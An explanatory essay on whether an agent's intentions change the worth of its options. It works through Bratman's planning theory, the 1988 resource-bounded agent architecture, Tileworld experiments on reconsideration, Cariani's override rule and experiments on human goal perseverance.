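# Whether an agent's intentions change what its planning treats as worth doing

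## What an intention is, and the two questions about it

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, now or later, which guides an agent's further planning until the agent carries it out or drops it. Someone who intends to move house in June starts looking for a van, turns down a trip abroad that month, and stops asking herself whether to move. Much of the modern debate about intention goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who built his theory around planning. According to Kieran Setiya's entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks deciding in advance lets people make up their minds while they still have time to think clearly and carry through long projects that depend on what they will do next month. It also lets other people fit their own plans around them.

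A person who has decided on something clearly treats it differently from the alternatives, but it is much less clear whether her decision makes it any better.

On Wednesday, Ana decides to spend Saturday with a friend in another town. On Thursday, a hall near her home announces a concert for the same Saturday by a band she likes. She cannot do both, and if she had known about the concert on Tuesday, she might well have chosen it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a very similar case, in which a traveller has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a show close to home. The traveller has already paid for the train and the hotel. Ana has so far only made up her mind. She has paid for nothing, and her friend, who has given her a standing invitation, is not yet expecting her.

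### Wanting, predicting and judging best

Ana can reasonably want both to see her friend and to hear the band. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes the same point with his own example. He might desire to play basketball and desire to finish a paper, knowing that he cannot do both, and be perfectly rational, but he would be open to criticism if he intended both.

He states the demand in terms of plans. An agent's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent, relative to her beliefs, if she could carry out that whole plan while those beliefs were true. Suppose Ana misreads the poster and thinks the concert is on Sunday. She can then rationally intend both the visit and the concert, though she will fail at one of them. Once she notices the date, she has to give up one of the intentions, but she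 can keep both desires. Bratman defends the demand on practical grounds. He argues that people form intentions about the future largely to coordinate with themselves over time and with one another, and a plan that nobody could carry out is no use for that.

Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, on machines linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. He concludes that a player can aim at a target, and even hit it intentionally, without strictly intending to hit it. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states. One alternative is that the player does intend both hits, and the demand for consistency can sometimes be overridden. Ana's case does not depend on who is right, since she is not pursuing two unlikely goals to improve her chance of achieving one.

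Her intention is also different from a forecast. On Tuesday, while still wondering whether to go, she might have expected to end up on the train only because she nearly always gives in to this friend. Intentions and beliefs also differ in what a person should do when the world doesn't match them. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, use the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. Finding that she has not yet gone gives her no reason to drop the intention, and when Wednesday comes, she goes. If she had believed that she had already gone, the same discovery would require her to give up that belief.

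The judgement that an option is best is harder to distinguish from an intention, and it matters more to Ana's case. In his later work, Donald Davidson held that to intend an action is to judge unconditionally that it is desirable. If he was right, deciding is a kind of evaluating, and we don't need to ask whether Ana's intention affected her evaluation.

Bratman objected that people can choose between options when they know that neither is best. If two friends had invited Ana and the visits had seemed equally attractive, she could still have settled on one without thinking it better. The same is true of options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they differ too much to count as equally good. A sign of this is that a small improvement to one, such as a slightly nicer lunch, does not make it the better option. Weakening the judgement to "no worse than the others" does not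 help Davidson, because Ana could judge both visits that way at once but could not rationally intend both.

A person can also intend one thing while judging that another would be better, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Wallace and Kiesewetter's example is a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. Davidson replied that such a person judges against the novel only in light of the considerations they have in view, and still judges unconditionally in its favour. According to Setiya, few have found this convincing. If people can act against even their unconditional judgments, Ana could conclude on Thursday night that the concert would be better and still intend the visit, so her continuing to intend it is poor evidence that she rates it higher.

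### Whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs

All this suggests that intention is a distinct kind of mental state, as Bratman holds. Others think that an intention is just desires and beliefs arranged in the right way. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for an intention. Applied to Ana, they are that (1) she desires to see her friend, (2) she believes that Saturday will come and that taking the train then would make seeing her friend more likely, and (3) if she believed that Saturday had arrived, the desire and the belief would start her towards the station with no further practical reasoning. The third condition answers the objection that Ana already had the desire and the belief on Tuesday, when she was still undecided. She didn't meet that condition on Tuesday because she still had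 reasoning to do.

Sinhababu accepts that his account has to explain what Bratman calls the central facts about intentions: they control conduct, they have inertia, and they feed into further practical reasoning. He thinks familiar powers of desire, such as directing attention, can explain these facts where they hold, but he denies that they always hold. He limits his claim to how human beings happen to be built, and grants that an artificial agent could have intentions composed of something else.

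So the two camps disagree about what intentions consist of, and much less about what they do. Cariani, who writes about the design of artificial planning agents, considers the question of reduction to be of little or no importance for that purpose. Mere desires and intentions plausibly play different roles in the agent, and that is enough to justify treating intentions separately. The same holds for Ana. If something in her settles the matter of Saturday and shapes what she plans next, one can ask what it does to her planning and to her options without knowing what it is made of. (A functional test of this kind also leaves open whether a learned policy with no explicit planner could pass it.)

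### Options, reasons and worth

An option is a course of action an agent could take, whether or not she considers it. Going to the concert became one of Ana's options when tickets went on sale, and it would still have been one if she had never heard of it. Deliberation is weighing options against one another to decide.

Ana weighs reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts T. M. Scanlon's description of a reason as a consideration that "counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. Reasons can conflict, and one can outweigh another. For example, a person may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. A reason in this sense differs from whatever merely moves a person to act. If Ana's friend has had a bad month, that counts in favour of the visit even if Ana gets on the train because she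 wants to avoid her neighbours.

A rational requirement, by contrast, is that an agent's attitudes fit together, whether or not any of them is justified. If Ana intends the visit, believes that she must catch the nine o'clock train to make it, and does not intend to catch that train, her attitudes clash. She can resolve this by intending to catch the train or by giving up the visit. The same requirement applies to a burglar who intends a break-in and believes he needs a ladder, but has not planned to bring one.

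The value, or worth, of an option is how good it is to take. How good Ana judges or feels it to be is her evaluation, which may be mistaken. Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility: the probability of each possible outcome times its utility (a number for how strongly the agent prefers it), added up. Suppose Ana gives the concert an 80 per cent chance of going ahead, with a utility of 10 if it does and 0 if the singer cancels. Then

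$$EU(\text{concert}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

If the visit is certain and worth 9 to her, it comes to 7 after subtracting 2 for the train fare. On these numbers, the concert is slightly better.

The calculation doesn't include what Ana decided on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes its own example, a walker wondering whether to take an umbrella, in terms of acts, states of the world and outcomes, and does not include a previous decision about umbrellas. An intention can therefore make a difference only by changing which acts are listed, what probabilities and utilities the agent assigns, or what the outcomes are actually like.

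### Four meanings of one remark

Suppose Ana goes to see her friend, and someone explains this by saying that her intention changed what was worth doing. This explanation could mean four things.

Ana may never have weighed the concert, but simply seen the poster, remembered that she was busy on Saturday, and walked on. This is filtering, which means leaving an option out of deliberation because it conflicts with what the agent already intends. In this case the 8 and the 7 have not changed, and Ana never worked them out.

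Or she did weigh the concert, but found it less appealing than she would have on Tuesday. She now thinks that the hall has poor acoustics and that the band's last record was dull. If the utility she gives to hearing the band drops from 10 to 7, the expected utility of the concert falls to 5.6, and the visit now has the higher expected utility. This is re-evaluation, because only her opinion of the acoustics and the record has changed.

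A more mundane possibility is that the circumstances changed. On Wednesday night, after deciding on the visit, Ana bought a train ticket she can't return or resell. The fare is gone whatever she does, so from Thursday on the visit costs her nothing more and really is the better option, at 9 against the concert's 8. Her intention led her to buy the ticket, but it was the ticket that changed the comparison. The figures would be the same if her sister had surprised her with the ticket before she had decided anything.

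The strongest meaning is value creation, where Ana's choice itself makes the visit better, even though she has no ticket and no friend is expecting her. For the visit to become better than the concert, her choice alone would have to raise its value from 7 to above 8. Many philosophers distrust this idea because it seems to let people bootstrap, which means creating a reason to act merely by deciding to act.

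We can't tell from Ana's behaviour which of these happened, because she is on the train on Saturday morning in all four cases, and more than one may have happened together. We can separate them better by comparing Ana with a second woman who has the same tastes, beliefs, friend and bank balance, and a train ticket if Ana has one, but who has not yet made up her mind. If the visit is still worth more for Ana than for her, Ana's choice has created value. If it is worth the same for both, and they merely think about Saturday differently, the intention has affected Ana's planning but not the worth of her options.

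### The psychological question and the normative one

The first question is what the intention does to Ana's planning. This is a question about how her mind works, so an experiment or a working model of an agent can help answer it. Filtering and re-evaluation are possible answers. The second question is what, if anything, the intention does to the worth of her options. This question is normative, and measuring how Ana thinks or feels is not enough to settle it. Possible answers include value creation and "nothing". Changed circumstances also affect worth, but only in the way that any other event might, so anyone who thinks an intention matters to worth in its own right has to set them aside first.

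Answering one question does not settle the other. Ana may be right to walk past the poster even though the concert is the better option, if reconsidering her plans for every poster would leave her worse off overall. And even if she sincerely feels that the concert has lost its appeal, she may be wrong.

How closely the two questions are related depends partly on what makes something a reason. On a simple desire-based view, a fact is a reason for Ana to do something if it helps explain why doing it would achieve something she desires. If deciding on the visit weakened her desire to hear the band, then on this view she would have less reason to go to the concert, and a purely psychological effect would have changed the normative facts. A value-based view ties reasons to ends that are worth achieving, whether or not Ana wants them. If hearing the band is such an end, she has as much reason to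 go on Thursday as she would have had on Tuesday.

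## How an intention narrows and directs deliberation

Once Ana has decided to visit her friend on Saturday, she has new things to think about, such as which train to take, and fewer options to choose between. When a colleague suggests swimming that day, she says she is busy. When she plans her Sunday, she assumes she will have got home late the night before. Bratman's planning theory explains why it makes sense for someone with limited time to think this way. In the 1980s he and two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The design makes the theory easier to assess because it specifies which options the agent does and doesn't weigh.

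### What a plan contributes to later reasoning

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of an agent who plans to attend a meeting. She should work out how to get there on time and need not consider options that would stop her getting there. She can normally plan the rest of her day assuming she will be at the meeting.

Ana has to work out how to get there, which Bratman calls a problem of means. She has this problem as soon as she decides on the visit, because deciding to be in another town on Saturday doesn't settle how she will travel. She doesn't have to solve it on Wednesday. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in her plan as time goes by, with at least as much detail as she believes she needs to carry it out. She can put off choosing a train until Friday night, but she has to choose before the last one leaves.

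Ana's plans must be consistent, so they rule out some means as well as rival ways of spending the day. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman describes prior plans as filtering the solutions to the problems they pose. If Ana has already promised her car to her sister for Saturday, driving is not an admissible way to get to her friend, however convenient it would be.

Using an intention as an assumption takes more care. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary household robot, Bobby, which has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment, but not both. If Bobby intends to buy food, it can expect to have ingredients in the afternoon and plan to cook then. Van Zee and colleagues call this expectation a weak belief, because it depends on what Bobby intends, and distinguish it from strong beliefs about how the world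 is regardless of Bobby's intentions. If Bobby then discovers that it can't afford the food, it has to give up the intention to buy it, the belief that it will be able to cook, and any further plan that rests on that belief.

They are more lenient about the conditions an action needs beforehand. Bobby may intend to cook for guests who have not confirmed, as long as it doesn't believe they will stay away. The same leniency would let Bobby consistently intend to buy both the food and the equipment if some action in between would bring in the missing money. Oddly, if the only such action is robbing a bank, Bobby's plans may imply that it will rob one. Bratman's demand for means-end coherence is stricter, because it would require Bobby to settle in time on how to get the money.

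Plans are also partial, meaning they leave some things undecided. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who has planned a lecture, an errand, a meeting and a school pick-up but hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the pick-up, which they call temporal partiality. A plan has structural partiality when it settles an end but not the means, as when the agent intends to buy a book but hasn't chosen a route to the shop. People can't foresee much of what will happen, so detailed plans about the distant future are often a waste of effort.

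A partial plan also excludes less than a detailed one. Someone who intends to spend all her cash on lunch cannot consistently intend to buy a book with cash, but she can intend to buy the book without deciding how to pay, since she might use a card. If Ana had settled on the nine o'clock train, she would have to turn down a neighbour who wants help with a sofa at half past eight, but if she has settled only on the visit, she can help and take a later train.

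In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons". An ordinary reason, such as the friend's bad month, counts for or against an option when Ana weighs it, whereas a framework reason helps determine which options are relevant and admissible in the first place. Her intention makes the train timetable relevant and the concert inadmissible, without adding to the case for the visit. The term can mislead, because philosophers disagree about whether an intention can ever be a reason in the ordinary sense.

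Why should Ana let a past decision restrict her in this way? Mintoff (2002), in *How can intentions make actions rational*, links Bratman's term to a condition from the philosopher David Gauthier. Under this condition, it is rational to commit oneself and then deliberate only about compatible actions if one expects one's life to go better this way than if one had made no commitment. The condition compares committing with not committing, so Ana could meet it even if the concert is better than the visit.

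### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed their design to deal with the fact that thinking takes time. While an agent is comparing its options, the world can change and make the comparison out of date. Decision theory, as they describe it, takes the list of alternatives as given and ignores the time and computation needed to compare them. Most planning programs of the time searched for a way to reach a given goal and assumed that nothing would change during the search. An agent with limited computing power has to find means to its goals and weigh alternatives, but it can't do either indefinitely.

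Their agent stores its beliefs, desires, and intentions, and organises the intentions into plans. It also has a library of recipes, which are ways of doing things that it knows but has not adopted. Cariani notes that researchers soon called the design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture, although the name does not appear in the 1988 paper.

Suppose new options came to Ana from two sources. A means-end reasoner takes a plan with gaps and proposes ways of filling them, such as the nine o'clock train or the coach. An opportunity analyser responds to changes in her surroundings and proposes options that may be unrelated to her existing plans. When she sees the poster, it proposes the concert. It can also respond to threats, such as a rail strike.

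Each proposed option then goes to a compatibility filter, which compares it with her existing plans. The train and the coach pass, but the concert doesn't. In deliberation, she then weighs the train against the coach. If she chooses the train, that new intention becomes part of her plan, and the filter checks later options against it. The means-end reasoner may also have more to do, since she now needs a ticket.

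The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. One suggestion in the paper is to check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. A filter this crude will make mistakes. It is "leaky" if it sometimes lets through an option that conflicts with the plan, and "clogged" if it sometimes blocks one that doesn't. If Ana's filter checks only her diary, it will let through the option of spending her last £50 on a coat on Friday, which would leave her no money for the train. It will block a long phone call with her mother on Saturday morning, though she could make the call from her seat on the train. Bratman and colleagues think a filter with these faults might still be worth having.

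Sometimes an agent discovers that it can't carry out a plan. If Ana learns that no trains are running, she has to drop her intention to take one, but she still intends to visit her friend, so the means-end reasoner searches for another way to get there. If her friend falls ill, Ana has to drop the visit itself. This leaves no gap in a larger plan, but Ana may still want company, and this desire can lead to new deliberation when an opportunity comes up.

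An option that never reaches deliberation has no score at all, not even a low one. Rao and Georgeff (1991) illustrate this with a formal model in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can stand for his seat again, run for the Senate, or retire. The model puts a value of 200 on keeping the House seat, 300 on winning the Senate seat and 100 on losing the Senate race. Phil believes that he could retire, but he has no goal of retiring, so the model assigns retirement no payoff. Phil's option is left out because he lacks a goal and Ana's because it conflicts with an intention, but neither agent has judged how good the excluded option is.

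### When a conflicting option gets back in

An agent that always ignored conflicting options would miss some very good ones, and it would carry on with plans that had stopped making sense. The architecture therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions that takes little computation to check and runs alongside the compatibility filter. If the filter blocks an option that meets one of these conditions, the option goes back into deliberation and the agent reconsiders the intention it conflicts with. The agent may still keep that intention.

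Bratman and colleagues distinguish five things that can happen to a proposed option. In four of them the option conflicts with the agent's plan, and the paper illustrates these with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has gone to fix a faulty display and has brought a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| Does the option fit the plan? | Does the override fire? | Result of deliberation | Example |
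|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The agent changes its plan | The contrast was turned off. Rosie turns it up and leaves the tube alone. |
| No | Yes | The agent keeps its plan | The old tube is repairable, but it would soon fail again. Rosie replaces it. |
| No | No | The agent would have kept its plan | Rosie ignores a spare tube that is worse than the one it brought. |
| No | No | The agent would have changed its plan | Rosie ignores a spare tube that is slightly better. |
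| Yes | Makes no difference | The agent weighs the option as usual | Ana considers a museum near her friend's house. |

Changing the plan is not always worthwhile, because deliberation takes time and effort. In another version of the story, Rosie works out that repairing the old tube is slightly better than replacing it, but only after a complicated comparison. It would have done better to fit the new tube and get on with its next job. Ignoring the slightly better spare is a mistake if Rosie could have compared the two tubes quickly, but it is right if the comparison would have kept Rosie from important work. In that case, Rosie does something worse than an alternative it knew about and would have chosen on reflection, but Bratman and colleagues say that this is no criticism of a well-designed agent. Ana can be defended in the same way when she walks past the poster.

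They call the agent cautious when the override fires and bold when a conflicting option fails to trigger it. Either can turn out badly, and no design can avoid every mistake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, although this will sometimes waste its time. If all the tubes are much alike, it should usually stick with the one it brought. A less sensitive override leads to fewer pointless deliberations but more missed opportunities. They suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the sensitivity itself if it noticed it was making too many mistakes of one kind.

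### What ignoring options costs

An example with invented figures illustrates this trade-off. On Friday evening, Ana's phone shows her twelve things she could do on Saturday. Three fit the visit, such as a walk along the river in her friend's town, and nine would mean staying away. Weighing each option takes time and effort worth 1 unit of value to her. The probability that one of the nine is worth 60 units more than going ahead with the visit is 0.2, and otherwise none of them is better.

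She will weigh the three compatible options in any case, so their cost makes no difference to the comparison. If she ignores the other nine, she loses on average

$$0.2 \times 60 = 12.$$

If she always weighs them, she never misses a better option, but it costs her 9. She could also begin with a quick check that costs 2 and fires only when one of the nine really is better. She then weighs the nine only when it fires, at an average cost of

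$$2 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3.8.$$

The result is different if the best she could hope for is an improvement of 5.

| What Ana does about the nine options | Average loss if the possible gain is 60 | Average loss if the possible gain is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 12 | 1 |
| Always weighs them | 9 | 9 |
| Checks first, and weighs them if the check fires | 3.8 | 3.8 |

When the possible gain is 5, she should put her phone away. Even a perfect check is worth running only if the possible gain is more than 19, because below that she loses less than 3.8 by ignoring everything.

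None of these procedures changes what any option is worth, and the saving comes from deliberating less. If one of the nine would be 60 units better than the visit, it is 60 units better whether Ana weighs it, runs a check or never looks at it. An existing plan can sometimes make a new option cheaper, for instance when one train fare serves two errands, but that doesn't happen here.

The check in this example is unrealistically good. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override fired exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent might as well skip deliberation and take the new option. Ana still needs to deliberate only because her check shows that one of the nine is better, but not which one.

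She also can't be expected to know that the probability is 0.2 or that the gain is 60, and estimating them would itself take effort. Bratman's view, as Cariani presents it, is that people typically reconsider or fail to reconsider out of habit, without thinking about whether to do so. What we should assess is the habit. If Ana's tendency to ignore posters for events on days when she is busy serves her well on the whole, it was rational for her to ignore this one. (Sticking to a decision in the face of temptation raises further problems, because the tempting option does get her attention.)

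### Testing the trade-off in Tileworld

How sensitive the override should be depends on the environment, and researchers began to study this with simulations. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of the 1988 design in a simple simulated grid containing obstacles, loose tiles and holes. The agent moves around the grid and scores points by pushing tiles into a hole until it is full, and some holes are worth more than others. New holes keep appearing, so the agent often has to choose between finishing its current task and pursuing another. According to Cariani, the set-up was an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

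Pollack and Ringuette considered two ways for the agent to deliberate. It could simply choose the hole with the highest score, or it could estimate how much each hole was worth for the effort involved. For a hole $h$ that takes $n$ tiles, with the agent at $a$ and the tiles at $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the estimate was

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}.$$

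LV stands for "likely value". The distances to the tiles count double, presumably because the agent has to walk out to each tile and push it back. Suppose a hole is worth 6 points, the agent is 4 steps from it, and the two tiles needed to fill it are 1 and 3 steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 6 / (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.5.

The override fires when a new hole's score exceeds the current hole's score by more than a fixed threshold, $v$. The agent rarely reconsiders if $v$ is high, and deliberates about every option if $v$ is minus infinity.

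Pollack and Ringuette recognised that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. For example, if weighing an option took Ana 0.1 units instead of 1, she could weigh all nine in 0.9 units, less than the check takes.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran experiments in a variant of Tileworld, using a clock instead of the override to determine when agents reconsidered. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their bold agent only after finishing what it was doing, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. "Bold" and "cautious" here describe an agent's standing policy, whereas Bratman and colleagues apply the words to what an agent does on a particular occasion. According to Cariani's summary of the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering,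 and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Suppose an agent is heading for a hole ten steps away, and making a plan takes as long as one step. A cautious agent, which replans at every step, takes about twice as long to get there as a bold agent, which plans once and carries the plan out. If nothing changes on the way, the extra time is wasted. But if the hole disappears after two steps, the bold agent walks eight more steps to reach nothing, while the cautious one turns round almost immediately. If making a plan took as long as four steps, the cautious agent would spend four-fifths of its time planning, which would be worthwhile only in a much less predictable world. The rate of change at which caution becomes the better policy therefore depends on how long the agent takes to plan.

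In Tileworld, a hole's score does not depend on whether the agent intends to fill it, but its likely value rises as the agent walks towards it. The six-point hole goes from 0.5 to 0.67 after three steps because the agent is now only one step away. An agent that reached the same square by accident would get the same figure, so the rise comes from changed circumstances, as with Ana's train ticket. The experiments show that commitment can earn an agent more points in a stable world by saving it time, without making any hole more valuable.

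### Cariani's proposal

Cariani argues that an agent should reconsider when something relevant has changed, and that the passage of time is a poor guide to this. An agent on its way to a valuable hole doesn't need to think about a much less valuable one. He prefers Pollack and Ringuette's override to a clock, but he thinks that comparing scores is too closely tied to one task. Another agent might only want to reach a target score as soon as possible. If it needs three more points and is heading for a distant eight-point hole, it should think about a three-point hole right beside it, but an override that compares scores will ignore that hole.

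We could generalise the rule by comparing how desirable the two options are overall, and reconsidering when the new one is better by more than some threshold. Cariani's minor objection is that a difference of ten points of desirability, like a difference of ten degrees in temperature, means nothing until we specify the scale. We could fix that by setting the threshold relative to a scale. His main objection is that the comparison requires too much deliberation. To find out how desirable the concert is overall, Ana would have to think about the acoustics, the journey home and how much she wants to see her friend, which is most of the deliberating that the override was supposed to save her.

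Others have treated the problem as one of metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to reason. In a Tileworld model by Schut and colleagues that Cariani discusses, the agent compares two numbers. The first is its distance from the hole it intends to fill. The second is its average distance from all the squares on the board, divided by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its intention if the second number is larger and otherwise reconsiders. For example, if the agent is 4 steps from its hole, with an average distance of 6 and an estimate of three new holes, it reconsiders because the second number is only 2.

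This takes little computation, but Cariani doubts that the two numbers are good estimates of desirability. They leave out, for example, how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He also questions whether an agent that only runs a simple test on its surroundings is reasoning about its own reasoning in any interesting sense. If any process that decides whether to deliberate counts as metareasoning, then every method of reconsidering counts, and the label doesn't help us choose between them. He concludes that we might as well look directly for features of the situation that are useful and easy to detect.

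His own proposal relies on what he calls the known determinants of desirability. These are the factors that contribute to how desirable an option is and that the agent can know, or reliably estimate, at almost no cost. For a Tileworld agent, they might be a hole's score and its distance. The override fires if, for at least one known determinant $d_i$,

$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i,$$

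where $\tau_i$ is a threshold for that determinant. Ana knows immediately how much she likes the band. If this puts the concert far enough ahead of the visit as entertainment, she reopens the question of what to do on Saturday, and only then does she consider everything else. The comparison is always with an intention that answers the same question. An option that answers a question she has not settled yet, such as what to do next month, has to wait until that question comes up in the ordinary way.

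Cariani allows that the determinants may play no part in the agent's deliberation itself. An agent could deliberate with one set of preferences and use a rough model of them to decide when deliberating is worthwhile. He suggests that if this is the best account of artificial agents, it probably belongs in our models of human planners too.

A rule that relies on information that takes little computation to get will sometimes go wrong, and some of its errors matter more than others. Suppose the agent is heading for the six-point hole, which has a likely value of 0.5, and the override fires if a new hole is worth at least 3 points more or is at least 2 steps closer. A ten-point hole appears 5 steps away, and the override fires because of the extra 4 points. But the two tiles the agent would need are each 10 steps from the new hole, so its likely value is only 10 / (5 + 20 + 20), or about 0.22.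 The agent deliberates, sees this and carries on as before, having lost a little time.

Suppose that the new hole is worth 6 points and is 3 steps away, with both tiles right next to it. It has the same score as the current hole and is only one step closer, so the override doesn't fire. But its likely value is 6 / (3 + 2 + 2), or about 0.86, and the agent would have switched if it had deliberated. Cariani mentions that the length of the whole path from agent to tile to hole could also be a known determinant, which would solve the problem if the agent can see the tiles. If it would have to go and look for them, their position is not a known determinant, and under the rule it has no reason to look. Cariani accepts this because an agent that investigated hidden factors before deciding whether to deliberate would lose the benefit of having settled anything.

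This is a good answer when little is at stake, but it is less convincing when the hidden factor is important. On Friday, Ana's brother messages her to ask whether she is around on Saturday. He has just lost his job and doesn't want to say so in writing. Nothing she can tell at a glance makes seeing him look better than seeing her friend, so she replies that she is away.

The twelve options can show how much such errors matter. Suppose the check is now free but unreliable, and fires a quarter of the time when none of the nine conflicting options is better. If it catches nine in ten real opportunities, Ana loses an average of 4.62 when the possible gain is 60, slightly more than with the perfect check that reduced her payoff by 2. If it catches only four in ten, she loses an average of 9.72 and would have done better to weigh every option. Most of that loss comes from the opportunities she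 never notices.

Adding more determinants would help her notice them, but an option has to stand out on only one determinant to trigger the override. With twelve determinants, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing its threshold, the override would fire about 72 per cent of the time, and the filter would save her little deliberation. How well the rule works therefore depends on whether a few easily checked features are good indicators of an option's overall value in the agent's surroundings. Cariani applies the rule to a single Tileworld example on paper and calls for simulations that compare it with the alternatives.

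## What experiments show about people who have committed to a goal

An agent built to the 1988 design never evaluates the options it filters out, but people may. Ana might walk past the poster, as that agent would, or she might consider the concert and decide that the band is past its best. Psychologists have mostly studied these two possibilities separately. Some experiments test whether people stick to a goal when a better one is available, and others ask people how much they like things before and after choosing between them.

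### Two restaurants and a rigged drift

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked people to steer a hungry character round a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants, which in the first experiment were also equally far away. The experimenters offered players a bonus for reaching one in as few steps as possible, and never mentioned intentions or commitment. At the key moments, sticking to one restaurant saved no steps and sometimes added some, so the instructions gave players no reason to do it.

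For comparison, an artificial agent played on the same maps. It treated the game as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model choices made one step at a time. At each square, it calculated the expected total reward of each option, counting both restaurants, and usually made the best move. It chose at random between equally good moves, and its choices did not depend on where it had been heading.

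Fifty students played ten rounds each, knowing that at every step there was a 10 per cent chance of the character drifting at random to a neighbouring square. In the tenth round, the experimenters waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then made the character drift one square the opposite way. This left the restaurant the player had been heading for two steps further away than the other one. Thirty-five players (70 per cent) went there anyway, and none of them suspected that the drift was deliberate. The artificial agent never went to the further restaurant in fifty simulated runs. Cheng and colleagues call this effect goal perseverance.

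Some of the genuinely random drifts in earlier rounds had similar results. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, players kept to the original one in 30 of 41 cases, while the agent split evenly. When a drift left the original restaurant further away, players still went there in 12 of 14 cases, and the agent in none of 10. The odds that players would persevere also rose by about 22 per cent for each extra step they had taken before showing where they were going. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer deliberation produces stronger commitment, which is plausible, but the experimenters did not control how long anyone deliberated.

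A second experiment, with twenty players, used barriers to create a crossroads between a fixed path, which led to only one restaurant, and an open path, which kept both within reach. Neither path was longer, so a player heading for the restaurant that both paths reached could take the open path without adding any steps. Players took the fixed path about 43 per cent of the time when the crossroads came at the start, which was not reliably different from chance. They took it 65 per cent of the time when the crossroads came after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six. The artificial agent had no preference at any distance. The players' preference for the path that ruled out the other restaurant is called self-binding.

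When the experimenters repeated this online with 61 people, the effect was smaller but still clear, with players taking the fixed path 64 per cent of the time after four steps. At the start, players took it only 34 per cent of the time this time, so people who had not yet had time to decide preferred to keep their options open. For half of the players, the experimenters moved both restaurants by one square in each direction, so that either path could lead to either restaurant. These players had no preference, which rules out the idea that people simply liked the look of one path.

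The third effect, temporal leap, is a commitment to the goal that comes after the current one. Twenty people played a game like Pac-Man with two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one dot, a new one appeared, so a player heading for the first dot could already be planning to eat the second. When the new dot and the leftover one were equally far away, players chose the leftover dot a little under 60 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards a new dot. The artificial agent again had no preference.

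Players gave up this third commitment easily. When the leftover dot was five steps further away than the new one, they chose it only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a new dot at the same disadvantage. In the first experiment, 70 per cent persevered when doing so took two extra steps. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but both results fit an agent that ignores small improvements and responds to large ones, as Bratman and colleagues intended with their override.

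### Why the players' moves do not settle the matter

These results show that people's earlier choices affect their later ones in a way that the rewards do not explain. They don't show whether players ignored the other restaurant or had come to think less of it. A model from the same research group illustrates the difficulty. In Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, an artificial agent begins by averaging the rewards of the two restaurants, $A$ and $B$:

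$$r = \frac{r_A + r_B}{2}.$$

As it moves, it works out which restaurant an imagined onlooker would think it was heading for. Once the onlooker's probabilities for the two differ by more than a small threshold (8 percentage points in the fitted model), the agent commits to one of them. If it commits to $A$, its reward becomes

$$r = r_A + \alpha\, r_{\text{decl}}, \qquad r_{\text{decl}}(s) = \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid A) + P(s \mid B)}.$$

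The second term rewards the agent for moving to a square $s$ that would make its goal obvious to the onlooker. If someone heading for $A$ is equally likely to take either path at the crossroads, while someone heading for $B$ always takes the open one, the fixed path scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 1, and the open path scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33. The agent prefers the fixed path, as people do. Without this term, an agent that picked a restaurant at random and stuck to it would persevere after a drift but have no reason to bind itself.

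With the weight $\alpha$ set to 5.5 to match human choices, the model returned to its original restaurant 90 per cent of the time in a version of the rigged round where the drift left both restaurants equally far away. People did so 95 per cent of the time.

After the agent commits, its calculation no longer includes $r_B$. We could equally say that the agent has filtered out restaurant $B$ or that it has re-evaluated $B$, lowering its value from, say, 10 to 0. The agent makes the same moves either way, and so would a human player, just as Ana takes the train whether she ignored the concert or no longer wanted to go.

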